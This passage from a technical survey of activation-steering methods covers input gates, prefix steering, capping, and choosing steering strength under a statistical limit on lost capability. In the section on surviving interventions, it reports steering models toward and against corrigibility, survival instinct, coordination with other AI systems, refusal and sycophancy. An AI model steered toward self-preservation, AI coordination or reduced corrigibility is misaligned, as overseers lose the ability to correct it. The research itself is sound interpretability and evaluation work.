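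In some of the reply's examples, the score barely reflects the lost capability. A model with a clamped dinosaur feature was asked to suggest names for a video channel about applying to graduate school, and it suggested names for a dinosaur channel. The judge gave it full marks for following the instruction and an overall score of 1.5 out of 2. The reply describes feature steering as a form of controlled damage that makes the model less useful in production.

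### What learned interventions cost

#### Training data

Training can work with few examples. *ReFT* used LoReFT to train Llama 2 7B to follow instructions. With 1,000 examples, judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 81.9% of the time. Using about 64 times as much data raised this to 85.6%. Training a chat version of the model on 1,000 examples took 18 minutes on one GPU.

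Cases where the behaviour should not appear are harder to cover. AxBench trained LoReFT only on answers that contained the concept and discarded the ordinary ones. This suits a test in which every answer should contain the concept, but it does not train the intervention to leave the model's behaviour unchanged on any input. For a selective change, a developer can add ordinary prompts to the training set, with the unmodified model's answers as the target outputs. The loss then rises whenever the intervention alters those answers. AlphaSteer needs ordinary examples for the same purpose, and Learn to Steer needs suitable pairs of completions for every kind of request.

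#### Overfitting

A learned intervention can also fit accidental features of its training examples. Each row of W has one weight per activation dimension, so a row has 4,096 weights in a model with 4,096 dimensions. If the training set has at most 4,096 activations and they are linearly independent, some choice of those weights matches any list of target values exactly, even a random one. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the intervention has learned the intended rule.

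Such accidents are common in synthetic data. In AxBench, a classifier that only counted words detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.914, close to the best method's 0.942. An intervention trained on such data could learn to respond to particular words and miss the same concept in other wording. Keeping r small reduces the risk. The test set should also differ from the training set in topic and phrasing, because held-out examples from the same generator tend to repeat the same patterns.

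#### Less insight into the change

A labelled SAE feature gives a developer at least a rough description of the direction, and the developer can look up the texts that activate it, whereas a trained R and W come without any description. *ReFT* leaves open how its interventions work and suggests that they may create new causal pathways in the model or strengthen existing ones. A LoReFT intervention that produces a behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how the model normally produces it.

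The methods differ in how much a developer can check. ReFT-r1 has one direction, and the direction's strength on each token shows which words it responds to. Learn to Steer produces a new vector for every prompt, so inspecting a few of them reveals little about the next. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* criticizes AlphaSteer on similar grounds, because its behaviour depends on three linked steps: the projection, the refusal vector and the least-squares fit. But with a single refusal vector, the developer can compute a · h for each token of a harmless prompt and see where the intervention is active when it should not be.

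## Restricting the intervention to the inputs that need it

Steering vectors and high clamps affect every request, and a learned intervention leaves unrelated requests unaffected only if its training data cover them. A gate solves this more directly by applying the intervention only to the inputs that need it. A developer can add a gate to almost any method because it is separate from the intervention.

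For a steering vector v with multiplier α, the gated change at token i is

hᵢ' = hᵢ + α · G · gᵢ · (m ⊙ v)

Here G depends on the whole prompt, gᵢ depends on the token, and m has one entry for each dimension of the activation. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry of m by the matching entry of v. G, gᵢ and the entries of m all lie between 0 and 1, and setting them all to 1 gives ordinary steering.

G, gᵢ and m can be chosen separately, and each limits a different kind of damage. Setting G to 0 leaves the model's response to an unrelated request completely unchanged. When a response does need steering, setting gᵢ to 0 at some tokens leaves those tokens unsteered, and zeros in m make the change smaller at the others.

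### A threshold and a probe

CAST (conditional activation steering) uses a second direction, c, to recognise the contexts that call for steering. As Fereidouni and colleagues describe it, the gate is a threshold θ on how well the current activation aligns with c:

g = 1 if cos(h, c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With θ = 0.3, an activation with a cosine of 0.31 gets the full steering vector and one with 0.29 gets nothing. Anything below the threshold passes through unchanged, but near the threshold a tiny difference switches the whole intervention on or off.

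DSAS, the method of *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaces the switch with a probability from a linear probe:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

h' = (1 − g)h + g T(h)

T(h) is the activation that the chosen steering method would produce. For a steering vector, T(h) = h + αv, so h' = h + gαv. A developer builds the gate for each layer as follows:

1. Collect sentences that show the unwanted behaviour, and neutral control sentences.
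2. Average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, and reduce the averages to a few dimensions.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart.
4. At run time, apply it to every token and use its output as g.

The toxicity tests used only 32 sentences of each kind. A probe overfits easily with so few examples, so step 2 keeps only five dimensions. The method uses averaging because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic.

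The control sentences need not be examples of the wanted behaviour. If the aim is to make the model refuse harmful requests, those examples are refusals, and a probe trained to separate harmful requests from refusals may misclassify an ordinary question about cooking.

The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations. Each method uses the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%.

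| Model | Unsteered | Steering vector, no gate | CAST | Steering vector with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.50 | 13.67 | 11.46 | 8.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.53 | 4.51 | 14.07 | 3.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.39 | 14.19 | 11.13 | 9.79 |

DSAS did best on all three models, although the comparison comes from the paper that proposes it. More surprisingly, CAST did much worse on Gemma 2 2B than steering without a gate. MMLU was 53.07% with CAST and 53.08% without steering, and perplexity also barely changed, so the gate probably fired too rarely to have much effect.

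### One vector with and without a gate

The clearest evidence that a gate can prevent capability loss comes from *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* by Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026). They tested a simple gate on four steering methods, including their own, COBRAS. The aim was to make Llama 3.1 8B answer more truthfully.

The gate checks whether a prompt resembles the data used to build the intervention. It scales every activation to length 1 and uses the angle between two activations as their distance.

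1. Collect activations from examples of the unwanted behaviour, here false answers.
2. For each example, find the distance to its 32nd nearest neighbour among the others. Take the 98th percentile of these distances as the reference, ρ_ref.
3. For a new prompt, find the distance ρ from the activation at its last token to the 32nd nearest unwanted example.
4. Compute g = 1 / (1 + (ρ/ρ_ref)²⁰⁰) and multiply the steering change by g at every token of the response.

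The intervention runs at half strength when ρ equals ρ_ref. The exponent is so large that a prompt 2% closer than ρ_ref gets about 98% of the full change, and one 2% further away gets about 2%.

Dalili and colleagues fitted every method on TruthfulQA and tested it on held-out questions from the same set. The first column gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, and the other two give accuracy.

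| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Fixed vector | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| Fixed vector with gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 20.4 | 60.4 |
| ODESteer with gate | 58.2 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 |
| SphericalSteer with gate | 61.7 | 47.3 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with gate | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |

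The fixed vector, made by contrastive activation addition, raised the model's TruthfulQA score by 18 points but cut its GSM8K accuracy by about two thirds. MMLU fell by only 1.8 points, so a developer who tested only MMLU would have thought the vector nearly harmless. With the gate, the GSM8K and MMLU scores returned to about their original levels, and the model kept 15.6 of the 18 points it had gained on TruthfulQA.

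Each method ran at a single strength, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a weaker vector would have preserved without a gate. The test was also fairly easy for the gate, because the GSM8K and MMLU prompts began with worked examples, which made them look different from TruthfulQA prompts regardless of subject.

### Adapting the direction is not the same as deciding when to act

ODESteer chooses a new direction for each activation, yet without a gate it still fell to 20.4% on GSM8K. The formula helps to explain why. ODESteer trains a nonlinear classifier to separate wanted from unwanted activations, then moves the activation in K small steps:

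h ← h + (T/K) u(h)

The vector u(h) points in the direction that most quickly makes the activation look like a wanted one. It always has length 1, so every activation travels a path of length T. A question about a common myth and a multiplication problem are steered in different directions but by the same amount. The classifier can supply a direction for any activation, even one from a subject its training data did not cover.

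Adapting the strength doesn't necessarily help either. COBRAS moves an activation towards nearby examples of true answers and away from nearby false ones, and it reduces the push when the activation already looks truthful. It does this with the factor

s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos(h, μ)))

where μ is the average direction from false to true answers and κ sets how sharply the factor changes. This works well if the prompt is about the target behaviour. But an activation with no relation to truthfulness is likely to be roughly at right angles to μ, so its cosine is about 0 and s is about 1/2. An arithmetic problem then gets half of the full push for no reason, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to 1.3%. SphericalSteer, which rotates the activation towards μ, adjusts its strength by a similar score and ended up at 1.0%.

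These methods measure how far an activation is from the wanted behaviour. That comparison only makes sense for some prompts, so a method that runs on every request also needs the gate, which checks whether a prompt is similar to those.

### Steering only some dimensions

CAST and DSAS add the whole vector once a gate is open. GAPS (Fereidouni et al.) adds two further gates that act separately on each dimension of the activation.

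**The separability gate** removes dimensions that carry little information about the behaviour. For dimension d, let A_d be the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A value of 0.5 means no information. The gate keeps the dimension only if

|A_d − 0.5| > 7σ₀, with σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples and σ₀ is the standard deviation that A_d would have by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps dimensions where A_d is below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 of each, as in the toxicity tests, the limits move to about 0.46 and 0.54, because more data can establish a weaker signal. The developer computes this gate once, and it never changes.

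**The posterior gate** depends on the current token. It models each dimension's values with two normal distributions, one for toxic examples and one for non-toxic examples, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the toxic one. For example, if the toxic mean is 2, the non-toxic mean is 0, and both standard deviations are 1, the gate steers the dimension only when its value is above 1. A value of 0.5 is already more likely under the non-toxic distribution, so lowering it would disturb the activation without making the text less toxic.

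Fereidouni and colleagues tested each part on Gemma 3 4B, with the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS comparison.

| Method | Toxic continuations | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 | 16.06 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 0.573 | 15.76 |
| DSAS with separability gate | 2.06% | 0.571 | 16.34 |
| DSAS with posterior gate | 1.26% | 0.572 | 15.29 |
| DSAS with both (GAPS) | 0.48% | 0.569 | 16.54 |

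Each percentage comes from 5,000 continuations, so adding GAPS to DSAS reduced the number of toxic ones from 176 to 24. The gain comes from stronger steering. The intervention does less damage at a given strength, so the developer can steer harder before capability loss reaches the limit.

The researchers chose the threshold of 7σ₀ on this same setting, which could make the result look better than it is, but thresholds from 5σ₀ to 9σ₀ all gave toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%. The effect was smaller in other settings. On Qwen 3 1.7B, toxicity was 4.06% with DSAS, 2.32% with GAPS, and 1.86% with the posterior gate alone.

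Gates on single dimensions have two potential problems. Elhage and colleagues noted that one could rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. A rotation would change which dimensions pass these gates, so the method may not work equally well on another model. Comparing normal distributions can also open a gate wrongly when a value is unusual. Suppose the toxic values in the example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. A value of −5 would then be more likely under the toxic distribution, because that distribution is wider. The gate would open and the vector would push the value down further, away from both means.

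### Limiting the intervention in time

A developer can also steer only part of a response. The behaviour may continue after the intervention stops, because later tokens depend on the steered ones.

#### Steering the first few tokens

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested this idea, which they called prefix steering. They steered the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then stopped steering. In one example, steering a single token made OLMo 3 7B begin its answer with "Sorry" and go on to refuse.

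A shorter intervention generally has to be stronger. Suppose that a researcher adds λr at a set S of positions and wants to replace this with one addition of βr at position j. If aᵢ is the attention that a later token pays to position i, the matching strength is

β = λ (Σ aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

If λ is 0.1 and a position receives one fiftieth of the attention paid to S, β is 5. This value matches the output of one attention head exactly if the attention weights don't change, and approximately if they change a little. The calculation doesn't give the best strength for controlling behaviour, because repeated steering also changes what the model later writes and computes.

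Zhu and Zhu tested the method on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five target behaviours: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token achieved, and generally preserved more accuracy on mathematics or on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Steering every token sometimes gave stronger control. The formatting results are the most informative because the model reasons at length between the end of the steering and its final answer.

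Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box. Steering worked better for refusals and for getting plain-text answers from models that usually box them. So prefix steering may be most useful where the model tends not to follow an instruction.

#### Steering a fixed share of the tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, spread the intervention over the whole response but set a token budget, which limits the share of tokens a method can steer. Their methods used the same vector and strength and differed only in which tokens they steered.

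Their simpler gate steers a token if its activation extends less than a set amount along the wanted direction. The other one, CLABS, also takes the recent past into account. If eᵢ is how far token i falls short of the wanted level and ēᵢ is a running average of recent shortfalls, it steers with probability

pᵢ = p₀ + κ₁eᵢ + κ₂ēᵢ

cut off at 0 and 1. For illustration, let p₀ = 0.3 and κ₁ = κ₂ = 0.2, and let each new token count for a tenth of the running average. A shortfall of 1 at a single token, after a stretch with none, gives a probability of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.52. If the shortfall persists, the average approaches 1 and the probability rises to 0.7.

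When the aim was to make Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B write fearful or sad text, steering about half of the tokens with CLABS achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them. A separate test measured fluency on general instructions while steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity of responses |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| Half, by CLABS | 23.9 |
| Half, by the simpler gate | 24.5 |
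| Half, at random | 30.2 |
| All | 41.2 |

Random selection steers as many tokens as CLABS does, so the difference between them comes from the choice of tokens. But perplexity doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, and these results don't show how the GSM8K score would change.

Both ways of limiting when steering is applied reduce the total amount of steering, but neither identifies the requests that need it. Prefix steering changes the start of every response, and a gate that has to use up its budget even on ordinary text will steer that text too. A developer who wants to leave unrelated requests unchanged therefore still needs a gate on the prompt.

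### Clamping only beyond a threshold

Activation capping, which *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) describes, combines a gate and a clamp. It changes an activation only if its value along a chosen direction passes a limit c. For an upper limit, the target in the common formula is

t = min(Rh, c)

If R = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c = 3, the activation (3, 4, 1) has a value of 5 along R, so capping lowers this to 3 and gives (1.8, 2.4, 1). An activation with a value of 2 doesn't change, whereas an ordinary clamp at 3 would raise that value to 3. To set a lower limit, the developer replaces min with max.

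The change starts from zero at the limit and grows with the excess, so capping avoids the sudden jump that occurs with CAST. The limit is also easy to interpret, since setting it at the 99th percentile of the values on ordinary text means that capping alters about 1% of ordinary tokens.

Capping uses the same number to detect a problem and to correct it. If a direction for toxicity is also active when a character in a novel swears, capping will change that passage too. CAST and DSAS can avoid this in principle, because they can use one direction to detect the context and another to steer.

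### Choosing the layer for each input

Interventions usually use the same layer for every request, but the best layer may vary. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) searched all the layers separately for each input, using two-answer questions about 13 behaviours. It measured steerability, which is how steeply the preference for the answer matching the behaviour rises as the multiplier goes from −1.5 to 1.5.

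Choosing the best layer for each input raised average steerability by 55% in Llama 2 7B Chat and by 86% in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, compared with the best single layer for each behaviour. The best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers away from that single layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. These gains are an upper limit for any practical method, since the search tried every layer on the test question itself and kept the best one.

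Gadgil and colleagues train a small network to predict from the prompt which layer to steer, and they report that it consistently outperformed a fixed layer. Steering at a more effective layer could allow a smaller multiplier and so do less damage, but steerability measures only control, so a developer would have to test for damage on capability benchmarks.

### How gates fail

#### Missed cases

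A gate that stays closed when it should open leaves the unwanted behaviour in place. On Mistral 7B, Dalili and colleagues found that COBRAS with the nearest-neighbour gate scored 42.7% on TruthfulQA, compared with 36.9% for the unsteered model and 66.4% for COBRAS without a gate in their main tests. GSM8K accuracy was the same as without steering, so a test of capability alone would not have shown that the gate blocked most of the intended effect.

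#### False alarms

COBRAS also has a gate of its own, which ranks each prompt against TruthfulQA prompts by how well the steering data cover it. If a share r of those prompts is better covered than the new one, the gate is

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

With p = 0.7, a prompt gets the full intervention up to r = 0.7, half of it at r = 0.85 and none at r = 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average values of g were:

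| Prompts | Average g |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 85.1% |
| Natural Questions | 49.9% |
| TriviaQA | 30.5% |
| GSM8K | 7.3% |
| MMLU | 0.0% |

Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google, and TriviaQA consists of trivia questions. In this test, both used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, while GSM8K and MMLU had their own formats, so the gate may have responded partly to the format. In a chat product, every request arrives in the same format, so false alarms could be more common than they were on GSM8K and MMLU.

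They can also reduce accuracy. With p = 0.9, which opens the gate wider, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 67.1% without steering to 60.3%.

When the behaviour that needs steering is rare, a larger share of interventions are mistakes. If 1 request in 100 needs steering, and a gate turns steering on for 95% of those and 5% of the rest, then out of 10,000 requests it steers 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about five in six interventions are mistakes.

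Fereidouni and colleagues note that their posterior gate assumes toxic and non-toxic contexts are equally common, and they suggest a lower prior probability of toxicity when most traffic is harmless. But a realistic prior could make the gate too strict for a single dimension. In the example with means of 2 and 0, a prior of 1% raises the gate's opening point from 1 to 3.3, so the gate would stay closed even at the toxic mean of 2. A gate on the whole prompt or token can use more evidence, so it is probably a better place to account for how rare toxic contexts are.

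A soft gate can also steer harmless inputs. If the DSAS probe gives a harmless token a probability of 0.05 and the multiplier is 10, the token still receives the steering vector at half strength. If the probe can't tell the two groups apart, g is about 0.5 everywhere, and the method falls back to ordinary steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* counts this fallback as an advantage, but the gate was supposed to prevent ordinary steering on harmless inputs.

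#### Sensitive calibration

The nearest-neighbour gate depends heavily on the percentile that sets ρ_ref. Dalili and colleagues varied it for COBRAS on both models.

| Percentile | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: GSM8K | Mistral: TruthfulQA | Mistral: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| 98 | 65.5 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 99.5 | 69.2 | 11.6 | 59.5 | 36.4 |

The best setting for Mistral ruins arithmetic in Llama, and the best setting for Llama barely steers Mistral. Part of the cause is that the reference distances come from activations on questions with answers, but the gate runs at the end of a prompt that has no answer yet. In Llama, the typical TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile of the reference distances and the typical GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd. This leaves a narrow range for a threshold between them, and the large exponent turns a small error into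 a complete failure.

A gate is less sensitive to its exact settings when it is calibrated on the kind of activations it will receive. COBRAS calibrates its gate on real prompts, and GSM8K accuracy in Llama declined gradually, from 49.7% to 43.6%, as p rose from 0.6 to 0.9. A developer can also reduce this sensitivity by choosing a lower exponent, but this causes more partial interventions on both sides of the threshold.

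#### No protection where the gate opens

Even a perfect gate does not reduce the side effects on inputs that receive the intervention. In Llama, COBRAS without a gate raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 45.1% to 82.8% but lowered the share of informative answers from 97.6% to 84.9%. A gate that opens fully on these questions leaves both the gain and the loss unchanged.

Gating can even increase the damage on inputs that trigger the intervention, because it allows a developer to use a larger multiplier. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* demonstrates this with a vector that steers a model away from bananas. Without a gate, the model continued "Once upon a time" with a sentence about programming, while the gated version, at twice the strength, continued with an old man and his children. But when the prompt was "A monkey loves eating", the gated model avoided bananas but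 wrote incoherent text about numbers and text files.

MMLU and GSM8K can't reveal this kind of damage if the gate is closed on their questions. A developer also has to test the model's abilities on prompts that open the gate, such as arithmetic problems that involve a common misconception.

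## Setting the strength under a limit on lost capability

A gate determines which inputs an intervention affects, but the developer still has to decide how strong the intervention should be. A small increase in strength can greatly reduce capability. When O'Brien and colleagues raised their refusal clamp from 10 to 12, MMLU accuracy fell by 23 points. A safer approach is to set the largest acceptable loss of capability before looking at any results, then choose the strength that affects behaviour most within that limit. Raj tested this approach on steering vectors made by contrastive activation addition (CAA).

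### Why the strength has to be found by testing

More steering doesn't always mean more of the wanted behaviour. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this with a simplified model in which steering with multiplier α changes the logit of each token z by αs_z, where the slope s_z is constant. The token's probability is then proportional to

p_z(0) · exp(αs_z)

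A token's probability rises with α only while the token's slope is above the average slope, weighted by current probabilities. This average increases with α because probability moves to the tokens with the largest slopes. Most tokens' probabilities therefore peak, and only those of tokens with the largest slope keep rising.

For example, suppose a vector for refusal has a slope of 2 for "Sorry", 1 for "I" and 0 for everything else, and the initial probabilities are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. At α = 2.25, "I" and "Sorry" each have a probability of about a third. At α = 4, "I" falls to 0.14 and "Sorry" rises to 0.84. A model steered this hard at every token might well write "Sorry" over and over.

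Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, as the strength increases, the probabilities of words unrelated to the target concept peak before those of related words. There should be a range of strengths that favours the concept before the probabilities collapse onto a few tokens. Developers can't use the theory to find that range in a real model, because it relies on assumptions such as each word belonging to exactly one concept. The peaks also move with the prompt. Developers therefore have to try several strengths on varied prompts.

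### Strength relative to activation length

Raj first rescales the vectors for all behaviours at a layer to their average length, m. If r is the average length of the unsteered activations there, the relative strength is

η = |α| m / r

Suppose the vectors for three behaviours have lengths of 3, 4 and 5, so m = 4, and that r = 20. The longest vector shrinks from 5 to 4 before use. With α = 1.5, the intervention adds a vector of length 6, and η = 6/20 = 0.3. If this vector is perpendicular to the activation, it turns the activation by about 17°. At a later layer with the same m but r = 60, the same α gives η = 0.1 and a turn of about 6°.

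Because r is an average, the relative change can differ between tokens. In the example, adding a vector of length 6 changes an activation of length 10 by 60% and one of length 30 by 20%. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the added vector to each activation's length.

### Choosing a strength within the budget

The full procedure has six steps:

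1. **Split the data.** Each behaviour has separate questions for building the vector, for making choices and for the final test. For sycophancy there are 900, 300 and 300. The three protected benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Each has a selection set of 1,418 or 1,500 questions and a held-out set of 1,172 or 1,500.
2. **Build the vectors.** CAA gives one vector per behaviour at every layer.
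3. **Choose the layer on behaviour alone.** Raj applies α = 1 and α = −1 at every layer and finds where the two behaviour scores differ most. He then tries nine values of α, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, on the nine layers centred there. He keeps the layer where the best gain in one direction plus the best gain in the other is largest.
4. **Measure the capability loss at that layer.** For each strength and benchmark, he computes the change in accuracy and a lower confidence bound on it.
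5. **Apply the budget.** A strength is acceptable only if all three lower bounds are at or above −ε, where ε is the budget. Among the acceptable strengths, he picks the one with the largest behavioural gain, separately for each steering direction. No intervention (α = 0) is always an option.
6. **Freeze the choice and test it on the held-out questions.** The intervention survives if the lower bound on its behavioural gain is above zero and all three capability bounds are still within the budget. Raj doesn't choose again after a failure.

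The confidence bounds come from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions with replacement 10,000 times and recalculates the change in accuracy each time. The steered and unsteered answers to each question stay paired, so questions that are easy or hard both with and without steering add little noise.

The earlier example, with m = 4 and r = 20, shows how the choice works. The gains and bounds here are again invented.

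| α | η | Behavioural gain | Lowest of the three bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −1.2 points |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.11 | −2.1 points |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.16 | −2.8 points |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.18 | −6.0 points |

With a budget of 3 points, the rule selects α = 1.5. With 5 points, it selects the same value because there are no candidate values between 1.5 and 2. With 1 point, it selects no intervention.

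Statisticians call this kind of check a non-inferiority test. It starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule this out (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026). Too little data therefore leads to rejection. A rule that accepted any intervention without a statistically significant loss would instead accept more interventions as the test set got smaller.

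In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead choose the strength that gives the most control on calibration data, freeze it, and only then check the capability loss. In the example, they would choose α = 2 and reject the intervention under all three budgets, even though α = 1.5 gives nearly the same gain with less than half the possible loss. Their rule suits a comparison of methods at full effect, but a developer looking for a usable setting should apply the budget during the search.

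Raj's procedure has a similar weakness in how it chooses the layer. He measures capability only after fixing the layer, so he would miss any layer that gave slightly less behavioural gain with far less damage.

### How many interventions survived

Raj applied the procedure to four models: Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 2 7B Chat. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. With two directions per behaviour, this makes 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 settings for each budget.

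| Budget | No intervention chosen | Intervention chosen | Survived the held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages exclude settings where the rule chose no intervention. Across all 56 settings, an intervention survived in only 16% under a 1-point limit, compared with 71% under a 3-point limit.

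Most failures at the 1-point budget were on the capability test, which only 9 of the 24 interventions passed, while 23 still had a clear behavioural effect on new questions. At 3 points, 48 of 55 had a clear behavioural effect and 44 passed the capability test. Some interventions appear under more than one budget. Across the 109 distinct interventions, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the held-out questions.

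With a limit of 3 points, 8 of 14 interventions survived in Mistral and 12 of 14 in Qwen2.5. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, but between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5, which has only 28. MMLU often set the lowest bound on strength in Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often did in the other three models. A developer who limited losses only on MMLU would therefore have accepted some strengths that lost too much on HellaSwag.

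### Why a 1-point budget needs large test sets

Low survival at 1 point doesn't necessarily mean that the interventions did more than 1 point of damage. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that the noise depends on the flip rate p, the share of questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly. If neither version is better overall, the standard error of the accuracy change over N questions is

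√(p/N)

The reported flip rate for compressed models is about 10%. With 1,500 questions, that gives the measured change in accuracy a standard error of 0.82 points. If the lower bound is set 1.96 standard errors below the measured change, it is 1.6 points lower. An intervention that flips 10% of answers but does no net harm would therefore have a lower bound of −1.6 points if the measured change were exactly zero, and would fail a 1-point limit on lost accuracy. To pass, its measured accuracy would have to rise by at least 0.6 points.

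The next table gives the chance that a harmless intervention passes. It treats the three benchmarks as independent, with 1,500 questions each.

| Flip rate | Distance from measured change to lower bound | Chance of passing all three at 1 point | At 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 points | 48% | over 99% |
| 5% | 1.1 points | 7% | over 99% |
| 10% | 1.6 points | 1% | 88% |

Weak interventions probably flip few answers, so the first two rows are the most relevant to the 1-point budget. Noise alone could produce the observed survival rate of 37.5%, and Raj acknowledges that the rate may partly reflect conservative bounds. The results at 3 points are easier to interpret because harmless interventions would nearly always pass.

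Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. The same algebra gives the number needed for a harmless intervention to pass one benchmark 80% of the time:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² p / ε²

For a flip rate of 10%, this is about 7,840 questions at a budget of 1 point, 871 at 3 points and 314 at 5 points. Halving the budget quadruples the number of questions needed. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, which is enough for a 1-point budget at this flip rate, but questions from the same subject may not be independent. When Kotawala allowed for this, the number of neighbouring MMLU-Pro leaderboard positions that the data could not reliably separate rose from 4 of 9 to 6 of 9.

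*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a margin of 2 points because a test with 2,000 questions can't detect a smaller loss. That margin reflects the test's precision, but the acceptable loss in a product depends on its users. A developer should start from that loss and work out how many questions are needed to detect it. If there aren't enough questions, a wider margin is better than a narrow one that rejects interventions more or less at random.

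#### Why the held-out test is still necessary

With the limit at 3 points, all 55 chosen interventions passed the capability check during selection, but 11 failed it on new questions. Some such failures are expected because the chosen intervention is the strongest one that passes. It is often close to the limit, so it may have passed only by chance on the first sample. Testing more strengths makes a chance pass more likely.

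A developer can also reduce this problem during selection. One option is Learn-Then-Test, a statistical framework described in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which makes each test stricter as the number of candidate settings grows. Another option is to test the strengths in a fixed order, from weakest to strongest, and stop at the first failure. This needs no stricter threshold, because each strength is tested only if all the weaker ones passed.

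### What the protected benchmarks missed

An intervention can stay within the limit on lost capability and still damage an ability that nobody tested. Raj found that interventions chosen under a 3-point limit, without using WikiText-2 or GSM8K in the selection, raised WikiText-2 perplexity by an average of 6.6% and lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 10.2 points.

Stronger interventions tended to do more harm. The intervention strength η had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss in text prediction and 0.57 with the drop in GSM8K score.

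Only 14 of the 56 drops in GSM8K accuracy were statistically significant, but the test had just 64 questions, so the other 42 could also be real. If steering flipped 20% of the answers, the standard error would be 5.6 points and the 95% interval would extend about 11 points either way, so a real loss of 10 points would usually go undetected. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) rightly adopts the rule that failing to find a difference is never evidence that there is none.

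A developer who cares about arithmetic should therefore include GSM8K in the protected set from the start, with far more than 64 questions. At the same flip rate, the formula above gives about 1,740 questions for a budget of 3 points.

### From multiple choice to free text

Raj chose every strength using questions with two possible answers. To test whether the effect carried over to ordinary responses, he had the models answer 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, again with the interventions chosen at 3 points. A language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each response showed the behaviour.

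| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. It could lower refusal but not raise it, and steering against hallucination slightly increased it. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgements. Before the rating, Raj removed the responses that Llama 3.1 never finished (7 of 24 when steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination), together with the matching responses from the other conditions.

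Changing the subject also weakened the effect. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-technology research and tested them on the other subject. The score moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and clearly in 9. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, typically less than half of that effect remained on the new one. Hallucination steering did better on 150 two-answer questions from TruthfulQA, moving the score as intended in 7 of 8 cases. The answer format therefore seems to matter at least as much as the subject, and a developer whose product writes free text should choose the strength by testing on free text.

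### Comparing the vector with random directions

Any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers, so a behavioural gain could have little to do with the behaviour's own direction. Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with three sets of 20 control vectors:

- random directions with the same length as the CAA vector;
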